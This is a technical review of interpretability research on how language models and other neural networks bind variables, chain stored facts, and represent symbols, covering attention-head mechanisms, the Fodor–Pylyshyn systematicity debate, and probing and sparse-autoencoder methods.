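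Training went through three phases. For the first 800 steps, the network learned only that the answer is a number, and its accuracy was about 12 per cent. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent as the network learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut works well because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. From about step 34,000, accuracy rose again, ending above 99.9 per cent regardless of the chain's length.

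Wu and colleagues traced the value through the trained network by patching in vectors from a program with a different number at the start of the chain and recording which patches made the network output the new number. Suppose a=5 comes some way down the program. Heads in layers 6 and 7 copy the value from "5" to the "a" in "b=a". Heads in layers 7 to 9 then copy it to the "b" in "c=b". One of these, head 3 in layer 8, takes part in both the second and third steps of longer chains. By layer 10 the value has reached the "c" in the final line, and three heads in layer 11 carry it to the position that produces the answer.

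If a=5 is the first line, the network usually sends the number directly to the end of the program after layer 1 instead. The early shortcut therefore remains in the trained network, and the general method overrides it when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. The network solves four-step chains, but how it does so is only partly explained, because patching single positions did not trace the value past the second step.

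The variable names and the numbers occupy separate subspaces. Replacing 10 components of the vector changed the number as intended in 92 per cent of cases, and replacing 26 others changed the variable in 87 per cent.

The vectors on the assignment lines can't depend on the query, because the query comes after them. If the network resolves b to 5 on the line "b=a", it must do so whether or not the last line asks about b, and the same holds for the distractors. In this respect the network differs from the models that Oh and Demberg studied, which did not apply the swap until the question arrived. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network tracks only what it needs for the lookup, not the whole state of the program, but it can't start selecting until the last line.

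### Questions that need two stored facts

Chaining is harder when the facts are stored in the weights. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then recall his wife, Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the answer to the first step and the starting point for the second. If the model is allowed to write out its reasoning, it can name Lennon first. Otherwise, it has to do both steps in a single pass through its layers.

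Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the bridge and the answer in six models. They copied a vector into a prompt for describing an entity and checked which entity the model described. When Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge first appeared at layer 7.7 of 40 on average, at the word "Imagine", and the answer at layer 16.9, at the last word. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same order in a model trained on such questions, with the bridge in place by layer 5.

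This order suggests that models may fail because the bridge forms after the layers that store the second fact. Biran and colleagues tested this by back-patching, which means taking a vector from a later layer, inserting it at an earlier layer on the same token and letting the model continue from there. Back-patching corrected the answers to 32–66 per cent of the questions that the models had failed despite storing both facts.

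The result shows that a second pass through the same layers can help, but the percentages are a best case, because the researchers counted a question as rescued if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a 40-layer model has hundreds of combinations. The timing evidence is mixed. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later in failed cases than in successful ones, most clearly in Llama 3 8B (layer 11.9 against 8.9), but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

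Models often fail to combine facts even when they have every fact they need. In Liu, Liu and colleagues' *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), when Llama 3 8B answered every single-fact question correctly, it still failed the combined question in 41 per cent of cases with two steps and 59 per cent with three or four. For GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, the figures were 56 per cent with two steps, 73 with three and 81 with four. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that such gaps mix failures of reasoning with unreliable recall of individual facts, so some of these failures may have a simpler cause.

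Liu and colleagues also question whether models always proceed step by step. On two-step questions, they found the expected order. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, however, the final answer was readable at the last word by layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge wasn't readable at the subject until layer 5.6. The model therefore can't have derived the answer from that bridge. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention layers select among them.

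Shortcuts could produce the same pattern. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer "United States" because her name and that country often occur together in its training data. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use this example to explain why they excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

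*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports tests from January 2026 with questions that are hard to guess, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 60 per cent of two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step questions right without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4, from 2023, got 10 and 4 per cent. Every model was at or near chance with four steps. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so its scores are less certain than the others.

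Gemini got those scores with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question. This filler raised its accuracy from 46 to 60 per cent on questions with two steps and from 18 to 34 per cent on those with three. Filler gives the model more positions to compute at but no more layers, and the number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence. The extra positions must help in some other way, perhaps by letting the model recall more candidates in parallel.

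When the prompt gave the facts as tables, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all two- and three-step questions correctly if the problem and tables were repeated several times, and more than 75 per cent of four-step questions. The difficulty is therefore largely in recalling facts from the weights early enough to use them, and less in chaining them.

### Repairing the bridge

A model fine-tuned on the fact that a person is now a citizen of Japan can state this but often can't name the head of state of that person's country, which requires combining the new fact with another. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models failed to combine two facts learned through fine-tuning, but could succeed when one of the two came from their original training.

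*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) traced the failure to the form in which fine-tuning stores the new fact. Three models of seven or eight billion parameters combined their own facts in 51 to 54 per cent of the test questions, but only about 30 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning had replaced the first fact. In Qwen2.5 7B, the second step finishes reading the vector at the phrase for "that person's country" at layer 24 of 28. At that layer, the vector was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and 38 per cent afterwards. The model had learned to produce the new country's name near its output, but the second step still mostly received the old country.

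Shi's remedy adds two terms to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}+w(\mathcal L_{\text{read}}+\mathcal L_{\text{keep}}),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{read}}=\frac{\lVert h_t(d)-e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t(d)$ is the vector at layer *t* at the end of a description *d*, such as "the country of citizenship of" that person. The target $e_t(o)$ is the original model's vector at the same layer for the new country's name in a neutral sentence. The last term keeps other people's countries unchanged. With this training, the models answered 62 to 71 per cent of the two-step questions correctly, more than with their original facts. Swapping the old country back into the vector cut performance sharply, so the second step used the repaired vector.

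Another approach is to run the same layers several times, so that a bridge entity that appears too late in one pass can be used in the next. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), the length of chain a looped model could follow and the number of intermediate entities readable inside it grew together as loops were added. However, *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a looped transformer whose bridge was readable but not in the form the next pass needed, a problem close to the one Shi diagnosed. Making the bridge more like an ordinary word vector improved the answers.

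### What measures of coherence capture

A model can update a fact and use it in a chain of inferences even when its other bindings don't agree with the result. Researchers have proposed several measures of coherence, but each covers only part of what this report means by the word.

*Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) measures whether layers depend on one another. If layer *i* adds $g_i(h)$ to its input *h*, and layer *j* adds $g_j$ of whatever it receives, the part of the result that neither layer produces alone is

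$$\delta_{ij}(h)=g_j\big(h+g_i(h)\big)-g_j(h)$$

When this value is zero, the second layer does the same thing with or without the first. Answering a two-step question requires a value above zero because the second step must depend on the bridge. But a large value shows only that the layers interact, and their interaction could just as well produce a wrong binding.

Other measures concern whether a text makes sense. In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), a probe on Gemma 3 4B separated coherent from incoherent philosophical statements. Its accuracy rose from 0.50 before the first layer to 0.79 at layer 18, while classifiers that used only the wording stayed near chance. A second probe predicted the model's own verdict with an accuracy of 0.92, so the vectors reflected what the model was about to answer more closely than whether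 the statement was coherent. The test used only 85 statements, each presented alone, so it provides little evidence about agreement between distant parts of a text.

A model can also represent an incoherent text as if it were coherent. *When Context Misleads* (2026) studied Dutch passages that readers tend to accept even though the word "again" doesn't fit the context. In a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2 model, the vectors for these passages were close to those for passages where the word did fit.

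A proxy for coherence across layers, used in a "coherentist" account from August 2026, shifted in 14 models when a text explicitly contradicted itself. This is evidence that the models detect the contradiction, but it doesn't show that their other bindings form a consistent whole. Comparing two neighbouring statements is enough to detect an explicit contradiction, and Bogdan and Lindsey's prior-entity slot supports this kind of comparison.

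Grant and Wang's *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* comes closest to measuring agreement across different ways of asking. They compared a model's vectors across paraphrases and separated the directions that stayed the same from those that varied most. Twenty stable directions were enough to retrieve facts with 60 to 68 per cent accuracy. Yet the varying directions affected the output 3.5 to 26.5 times as much as control directions with the same variance. Models therefore have some content that survives rephrasing, but their answers also depend strongly on the phrasing.

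### One picture or many lookups

Most of the evidence from ordinary language models suggests that they assemble local bindings when a question arrives. Tang and colleagues could read the contents of the box being asked about, but not those of all the boxes. Oh and Demberg's models kept the original pairs and redirected the lookup. The removal errors are the strongest evidence, because a model with a single up-to-date representation of seven boxes would not lose the pill in Box 3 when someone takes a different pill from Box 0.

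The best evidence that networks can represent a whole state comes from those trained on narrow tasks. Drożdż and Heilbron cite models trained on moves in the board game Othello. These models develop an internal representation of the board that supports predictions even for positions no real game could reach. Li and colleagues' models compute the full order of the objects. In both tasks, a network that kept only local records would do badly because the next output depends on the whole state, which is rarely true of the next word in a story.

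Even in such tasks, accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a consistent representation. Drożdż and Heilbron also cite a transformer that predicted routes through a city almost perfectly, although its implied street map was spatially incoherent.

A more direct test for ordinary text would be to ask a model several questions about the same story, each in a separate run. After the swap of boxes R and S, the questions could be what Box R contains, where the rabbit is and which box has kept its contents. If the model assembles each answer separately, its errors should be largely independent. If it draws every answer from a single representation of the story, one mistake in that representation should make all the answers wrong but consistent with each other.

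## Whether these mechanisms amount to symbols

A model that finds "beer" by matching a pointer to an address works much like a computer program, which stores values under variables and looks them up. Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether a neural network can do this. They also disagree about whether such a network would still be an alternative to a symbolic account of thought.

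### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), attacked connectionism, the view that the mind is a neural network at the level where it represents the world. Their argument has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A person who learned English from a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, but native speakers are never like that.
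2. The best explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts, combined by the same rules, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are combined.
3. Networks have no such parts. A unit that stands for "John loves the girl" has causal links to other units, but it doesn't contain a unit for John. Nothing stops a network from having this unit and lacking one for "the girl loves John".
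4. A network could be built to have recombinable parts, but it would then merely implement a symbol system, as a computer's circuits implement its programs.

*Systematicity redux* (2009) presents the result as a dilemma for connectionism. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is inadequate, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a symbol system, it isn't an alternative to one.

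The third step rests partly on the binding problem. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine a network with one feature for each person in each role, such as "John as agent" and "Mary as patient". The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally then activates the same features as the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. This is the same superposition catastrophe that occurred with coloured shapes. Adding a feature for every combination, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would prevent this confusion, but the network would need about as many features as the language has sentences.

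### Which step binding labels bear on

Smolensky rejected the third step, replying that Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked distributed representations, in which a whole pattern of activity represents a structure. His main example was his own tensor products, which he had already described in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) added that many researchers had already tried to build structured representations into networks, so structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement.

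Fodor and his allies objected that a tensor product doesn't contain its parts. The word "John" is physically present in a written sentence and can affect what a reader does, whereas the vector for John appears only after someone unbinds it from the product. Guarini's *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* sides with Smolensky, arguing that tensor products can account for systematicity without implementing a classical symbol system.

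Binding labels are also relevant to the third step, and they answer the objection about missing parts better than tensor products do. Feng and Steinhardt could change the content or the label at "France" separately, and each change had its own effect on the answer. The parts are therefore present and affect the answer, though they are directions in a vector rather than separate objects.

Attention also differs from the connections Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. They wrote that a link in a network diagram means only that one unit sends activation to another, and that it can't serve as a general pointer. In a transformer, the strength of the link between two positions depends on the current contents of both, so a lookback can use one position as a pointer to the other.

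The labels don't bear on the first step, which is about people and animals. They also don't answer a further question from Fodor and Pylyshyn, who granted that someone could build a network with a unit for "the girl loves John" whenever it had one for "John loves the girl". They asked what mechanism would ensure that only such networks occur. Since a language model acquires its labels in training, any answer has to come from how training works.

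### What would make a mechanism symbolic

Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a simple symbol-processing machine that writes "P" whenever "P&Q" appears on its tape. The example suggests three tests for a symbol. A symbol should be independent of content, since the machine's rule applies whatever P and Q are. It should have a causal role, so that the structure itself determines what the machine does. It should also be reusable with new combinations of fillers.

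The causal test excludes the names researchers write beside the nodes of a network diagram. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that these names can look like structured symbols, but the network would run the same way if they were changed.

A very small transformer passes all three tests on one artificial task. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) trained it on prompts that define words and functions. In one prompt, A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The model must infer that S outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again. It can then answer "A S B" with "blue red blue".

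They traced the answer to attention heads that record the function as a sequence of argument places, attach the new arguments to those places and read out the colours. The model scored 94 per cent on combinations of words and functions that were not in its training data, and edits to its activations changed the output as predicted. This is a clear case of a network reusing roles with new fillers, but the model has only four layers and the task is artificial.

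### Three kinds of attention head in Llama 3

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for symbols in a full-sized model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They asked the model to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB, a kind of pattern psychologists had earlier used to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. Given "cup fox cup", "sun map sun" and "ink oak", the model should answer "ink". The words are random, so knowing their meanings doesn't help. Llama got 95 per cent right.

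According to the team, three kinds of attention head produce the answer. Symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each example with the two before it and mark it as an A or a B. Symbolic induction heads predict the next variable. Retrieval heads then find the word that currently fills that variable.

To separate variables from words, the researchers patched activations between two prompts with the same correct answer:

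| | Completed examples | Unfinished example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt (ABA) | cup fox cup, sun map sun | ink oak | ink |
| Other prompt (ABB) | fox cup cup, map sun sun | oak ink | ink |

The third word of each example is the same in both prompts, but it is an A in one and a B in the other. If the patch carried only a word, the model should still answer "ink". If it carried the variable, the original prompt should now follow the ABB rule and produce "oak", which is the right answer to neither prompt. The researchers measured the shift with the score

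$$s=\big(f^{*}_{\text{oak}}-f^{*}_{\text{ink}}\big)-\big(f_{\text{oak}}-f_{\text{ink}}\big)$$

where *f* is the model's score for a word before the patch and *f*\* its score afterwards. Large effects appeared at the third word of each example in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. A separate patch, which changed the word but not the rule, had its effect at the end of the prompt in later layers.

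| Heads | Layers | Where they attend | What their output resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | From the third word of an example to the earlier word that matches it | The variable, with traces of the word |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | From the end of the prompt to the third word of each example | The variable, with traces of the word |
| Retrieval | Late | From the end of the prompt to the word that should come next | The word |

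When Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to remove almost all of the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers to get the same effect. This control makes the hypothesis easier to support, because the lowest-scoring heads are the least likely to matter. Yang and colleagues also call the high-scoring heads sufficient, but they mean that patching them changes the answer as predicted. Unlike Prakash and colleagues in their work on the box task, they didn't test whether these heads could do the task with the others switched off.

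The heads clearly pass the causal test, and they pass the reuse test for random words. They only partly pass the content-independence test, because the first two kinds of head still carry some information about the particular word. The "variable" may also be less abstract than its name suggests. The team hypothesizes that the value vectors of the abstraction heads carry a word's position in its example, so "A" would mean "same as the first word", which is close to an ordering ID.

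The symbolic induction heads are largely the same as heads already known to produce function vectors, which are summaries of a task that a model computes from examples. Their scores correlated at 0.82 with those of function-vector heads, but at only 0.13 with those of ordinary induction heads. The study therefore mostly gives a new account of what known heads do.

### Training a model to bind from scratch

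A pretrained model can't show why such mechanisms develop, because nobody can rerun its training under different conditions. Li and Webb therefore trained small transformers, with the same design as GPT-2 Small, on sequences that each contained a complete example followed by an unfinished one, such as "cup fox cup ink oak".

Their main measure is the flip rate. They average the model's vectors at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same words. They then take a new ABA prompt and edit the vector *z* at its third word, in every layer at once:

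$$z\leftarrow z-\bar z_{\text{ABA}}+\bar z_{\text{ABB}}$$

The prompt counts as flipped if the model now gives exactly the answer that the opposite rule requires, here "oak" instead of "ink". Averaging removes most of what is specific to particular words, so a high flip rate means the model represents the rule in much the same way whichever words express it.

| What varied | Least diverse setting | Most diverse setting |
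|---|---|---|
| Words in the vocabulary | 0% with 50 words | Near 100% with 500 or more |
| Training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |
| Rules, with a 100-word vocabulary | 5% with 2 rules | 95% with 10 rules |
| Words tied to one role | Near 0% with all words tied | 98% with none tied |

The result for training examples is weak evidence about symbols, because the models trained on few examples didn't learn the task at all. The vocabulary result is more informative. With 100 words, models solved new prompts but had a flip rate of only 5 per cent, so they had found some other method, which Li and Webb call statistical. The models may have learned a separate check for each word, such as "cup came first and third". That is feasible for 100 words, but a single general comparison is much easier to learn for 10,000.

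These flip rates also come from a single point in training, when accuracy first reached 95 per cent. With 50 or 100 words, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long past that point. Wu and colleagues' network similarly learned a shortcut for chains of variables before it learned the general method. A much smaller transformer, with two layers, already had a flip rate of 96 per cent on the 50-word task when it became accurate. A small vocabulary therefore delays the shared code in the larger model but doesn't prevent it.

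Tying words to roles in training gives the model a shortcut. If "cup" appears only as an A, the model can infer the ABA rule from "cup" in third place without comparing words. To check for this shortcut, Li and Webb swapped the roles at test time. With a 100-word vocabulary and every word tied to a role, models failed these reversed prompts. They also measured the flip rate on reversed prompts, so its fall from 98 per cent to near zero may be partly due to that failure rather than to the loss of a shared code on ordinary prompts. Models with larger vocabularies handled reversed prompts well even when every word had been tied to one role.

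A second task tested binding directly. The model received two pairs and a query, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and had to answer "tall". Li and Webb edited the vector at the query, swapping the average for first-listed entities with that for second-listed ones. The flip rate, which is how often the model then gave the other entity's attribute, was 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five words and at or near its maximum with all larger vocabularies. The rate fell from 100 to 44 per cent as tokens became tied to the role of entity or attribute.

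That last result seems hard to reconcile with Feng and Steinhardt's finding of binding IDs in models trained on ordinary text, where "Alice" is nearly always an entity and "friendly" nearly always an attribute. The variety of that text presumably outweighs the effect of fixed roles, as a large vocabulary did in the pattern task, but no one has tested this in a large model.

### If the architecture isn't needed

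Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that seem useful for handling symbols. They also trained a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and receives all the words as one long vector.

| Network | Flip rate on the pattern task |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate MLP weights for each position | 100% |
| Same matrix for queries, keys and values | 100% |
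| Small network in place of the query–key product | About 90% |
| Plain multilayer perceptron | 100% |

The plain network needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, twice as many as the transformer. It also reached a flip rate of 100 per cent on the binding task.

A plain multilayer perceptron, close to the kind of network that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, learned a code for a rule that worked across thousands of words. This is a problem for the claim that a network must have symbols built in. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted the design to guarantee systematicity, and this one doesn't, because it relied on the words themselves when it had a small vocabulary with fixed roles. On this evidence, systematicity comes from varied experience. If human minds have to be systematic, the network explanation is incomplete, but if people also become systematic through varied experience,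 it may be the right kind of explanation.

The plain network's success is also narrower than its flip rate suggests. It has no separate vector for each word, so Li and Webb had to edit its entire hidden vector. The flip shows that the network has a common direction for the rule, but not that it marks the third word with a symbol. Each input position also has its own weights, so what the network learns about the third word doesn't automatically apply to the thirtieth. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, which matters in real text because Alice can appear anywhere. Attention may therefore still matter a great deal for a page of text, even if it is unnecessary for five-word patterns.

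Even the transformers only partly reproduced what Yang and colleagues found in Llama, developing symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. To apply the rule, the transformers kept the two query words in separate subspaces and rotated those subspaces so that the right word reached the output. Li and Webb suspect that a wider range of rules would produce the missing heads. Taylor Webb also co-authored the Llama study, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence.

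### The case against symbols

Binding labels vary continuously, unlike a symbol in a computer program, which either is the variable *x* or isn't. Positions in the middle of a long list also become hard to tell apart. This suggests that the labels aren't symbols, but Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a symbol system can behave imperfectly because of its physical medium or limited memory. They explain people's trouble with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" in this way. Confusion between positions in a list of twenty could come from a limit of the same kind.

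Traces of content are harder to attribute to a shortage of memory, which should affect all words alike. Yang and colleagues suggest that the traces in Llama's heads might help explain why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. *Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks* (Leshinskaya and Webb, 2025) summarises related work, including Idan Blank's finding that even heads specialised in a single grammatical relation respond to whether a sentence is plausible. Gustaw Opiełka and Claire Stevenson found heads that represent relations such as "opposite of" in the same way across languages, but these heads had no comparable linear code for "comes after".

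Some failures also look as if the model is following the wrong rule, rather than following the right rule with noise. For example, Tang, Zhao and colleagues found a removal tag that affects every box. A symbolic program could contain that error, but only if it represented removal without binding it to a place.

Almost all of the positive evidence comes from templates, and a mechanism that works on "cup fox cup" may play little role when a model reads a novel. This objection is weaker for binding IDs because, according to Leshinskaya and Webb's summary, the decoding method that Jiahai Feng and his co-authors developed on simple templates also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

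The evidence so far best fits Smolensky's position that symbolic descriptions are approximately true of a network, while the exact laws apply to its vectors. Yang and colleagues also conclude that Llama only approximates the architecture they propose. They see their results as evidence that innate symbols are unnecessary, but as support for Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that human-like reasoning requires some form of symbol processing.

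### Evidence that would move each side

The strongest new support for the symbolic reading would come from showing that a model trained on ordinary text can bind words in roles they never filled in training. Researchers could train a language model on a normal corpus in which a few words appear only as entities, then test it on text that uses those words as attributes. If the model bound them correctly, and exchanging their labels worked as well as it does for other words, the labels would not depend on a word's usual role. Li and Webb's models with large vocabularies passed a small version of this test. If binding failed mainly for such words, or for implausible pairings in general, the labels would look more like learned associations.

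To apply Fodor and Pylyshyn's own criterion, researchers could check, for a large set of relations, whether a model that correctly answers questions about "the lawyer saved the author" also does so for "the author saved the lawyer". A symbol system with limited memory might make occasional errors on both, but it would not reliably succeed on one and fail on the other. To address their demand that systematicity be guaranteed, researchers would have to repeat the test on models trained on very different texts and see whether any of them is unsystematic.

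## What a probe can find and what the model uses

Suppose a probe reads from a model's vectors, nine times out of ten, that Bob lives in Rome. This shows that the binding can be decoded. Probing alone does not show that the model uses this information when it answers, or the stronger claim that it uses the information in the form the probe found. For example, a probe could read the previous character's trait from Bogdan and Lindsey's prior-entity slot, but the model did not use the slot when asked whether anyone was tall.

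### Ruling out easier ways to succeed

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn a task instead of reading an answer that is already in the model's vectors. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this by training the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The model's vectors can't contain these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that predicted parts of speech with similar accuracy.

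*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. The objection matters for binding because "Paris" can belong to Alice in one text and to Bob in another. A useful control has to preserve any shortcut the probe might take, and for binding the most likely shortcut is position.

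*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict success from a hidden state, but the state's position alone also helps predict success. The control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

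Testing a probe on held-out fillers or sentence types helps rule out that it has only memorised combinations from its training data. Denning and colleagues' role classifier, for example, did well on some held-out constructions and badly on others. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that linear probes fail on new combinations of familiar factors.

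A third safeguard is to keep the text fixed and change the question. If the probe's output changes to match the question, it can't depend only on which words are present or which came last. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) applies the same idea to roles by asking whether one thing causes another and then whether the second causes the first. The direction of causation was decodable from the model's vectors even where its yes-or-no answers didn't reflect it.

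### Binding measured in bits

Huang and colleagues measure binding information, $I(O;Z\mid F)$, by subtracting the information a representation carries about a scene's features from the information it carries about the scene's objects. The subtraction is valid because a full list of the objects determines the list of features.

The main test used images of 18 coloured shapes, with eight possible colours and eight possible shapes. The total uncertainty about an image's objects was 39.9 bits, of which features accounted for 7.0 and binding for the other 32.9. The table shows what different probes recovered from DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer.

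| Vectors | Probe | Bits about objects | Bits beyond features | Share of available binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 | 12.5 | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 19.4 | 13.9 | 42.4% |
| All tokens for places | Attention | 36.8 | 31.0 | 94.1% |

The linear probe made 37 per cent fewer errors about objects than trivial guessing, which is respectable by ordinary standards. But nearly all of its success came from detecting which colours and shapes were in the picture.

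The quadratic probe did much better because it can multiply components of the vector together. Huang and colleagues also tried a restricted version, which scores a red square by taking the dot product of two projections of the vector, one that depends only on "red" and one that depends only on "square". It did only 2.4 bits worse than the full quadratic probe. Most of the binding information in the summary token therefore lies in how a colour part and a shape part of the vector line up, and a search for one direction per object would miss it.

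### Probes that compare two vectors

Binding IDs create a similar difficulty across tokens, because the probe must detect whether two labels match. Suppose each of two image patches belongs to object 1 or object 2. A linear probe gives each patch a score, *u* for object 1 and *v* for object 2, and adds the two scores. Pairs from the same object get 2*u* or 2*v*, and mixed pairs get *u* + *v*, which is halfway between, so no threshold can separate matching pairs from mixed ones. Multiplying the scores can separate them. If *u* is +1 and *v* is −1, the product is +1 for a matching pair and −1 for a mixed one.

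Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained such a probe on photographs. For patch vectors *x* and *y*, it computes

$$p(\text{same object})=\sigma\big(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y+b\big)$$

where σ squeezes the score into a probability. The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ project each vector into a small subspace, and the product compares the results, much as an attention head compares a query with a key. In DINOv2-Large the probe was right 90.2 per cent of the time. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time, and a threshold on the distance between patch vectors 77.2 per cent. The quadratic probe also beat a linear one, and one that first assigned each patch to an object and then compared the assignments.

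Training matters as much as architecture here. A model trained to match images with captions reached 82.9 per cent, while one trained to fill in missing patches reached 76.3. Layer depth also matters. DINOv2-Large represented two identical red cars in a picture separately in its middle layers but increasingly merged them in later ones.

The evidence that the model uses this signal is weaker. Attention weights in the next layer correlated with the probe's scores at only 0.16 to 0.20. When Li and colleagues shuffled the supposed binding component among patches, a standard measure of how well the model outlines individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. Shuffling any informative part of the vectors might do similar harm, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of shuffling a random subspace of the same size. The researchers say they haven't established a causal link between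 binding and performance on such tasks.

### Removing what the probe found

A common way to test whether a model uses what a probe finds is to delete the probe's direction from the model's vectors and check whether the model's answers get worse. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this usually removes too little of the information. Suppose a vector stores the same quantity twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can read *y* perfectly. The model's answers will get much worse if it relies on the first copy and stay the same if it relies on the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs *y*.

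Jiang tested this on small networks that track a changing state, such as whether the bits read so far contain an odd number of ones. After Jiang deleted a single direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang then kept deleting directions and refitting until no linear probe could beat chance, or until 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. On two of the three tasks, deleting a single direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9 per cent. Deleting the whole subspace reduced performance by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of task and network, compared with at most 3.9 per cent for random subspaces of the same size.

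The comparison with random directions is essential. On the third task, counting nested brackets, deleting 100 random directions reduced performance by 31 to 64 per cent, so a large drop after deleting the probe's subspace would have been weak evidence that the network used it. In one run, deleting the subspace reduced the probe's accuracy to chance but did not affect the network's performance, so the information was readable at that layer but unnecessary there.

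A probe may work best at one layer while the model relies more on another. In Pythia-160M, a probe for bracket counting performed best at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. The influence of decoded directions also varies between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), relations between broader and narrower concepts were decodable in four models, but in Qwen3 14B the decoded directions had only weak control over the next word.

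Exchanging two bindings, as Feng and Steinhardt did, is a better test than deleting one because it should produce a particular wrong answer. Some doubt remains about the form of the bindings, because a patch can produce that answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, according to a 2024 result by Aleksandar Makelov and co-authors that Jiang cites.

### What sparse autoencoders miss

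A probe tests for something the researcher has already named. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept. Wattenberg and Viégas warned that relations might be "dark matter" for such methods, present in the model but missed by a search for meaningful features.

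*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests this in a transformer with two attention layers, small enough for the researchers to work out the whole binding circuit. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a project member's write-up of what appears to be the same study, gives the details. Each prompt lists five to eight facts, each with an entity, a relation and a second entity, and then asks for one of the second entities, which the model always gets right.

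At the comma after each fact, one head in the first layer writes an address and another writes the payload, which is the second entity. The address for entity *E* and relation *R* is almost exactly a sum:

$$\text{address}(E,R)\approx\mu+u_E+v_R$$

This formula explains 99.8 per cent of the variation among 1,000 combinations. The second layer matches the question to the right address and retrieves the payload. When the researchers copied the correct address onto a wrong fact, the model's answers were split between the right fact and the wrong one. When they also corrupted the original address, the answers shifted firmly to the wrong fact. So the address can be decoded, the model uses it, and its form is known.

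The sparse autoencoders reproduced over 99 per cent of the variance in the vectors, but they badly fragmented the address. A feature's F1 score is 1 if it is active exactly when it should be. In the residual stream, the best features averaged an F1 of 0.958 for the payload and 0.195 for the full address. A linear probe read the full address from the same vectors without error.

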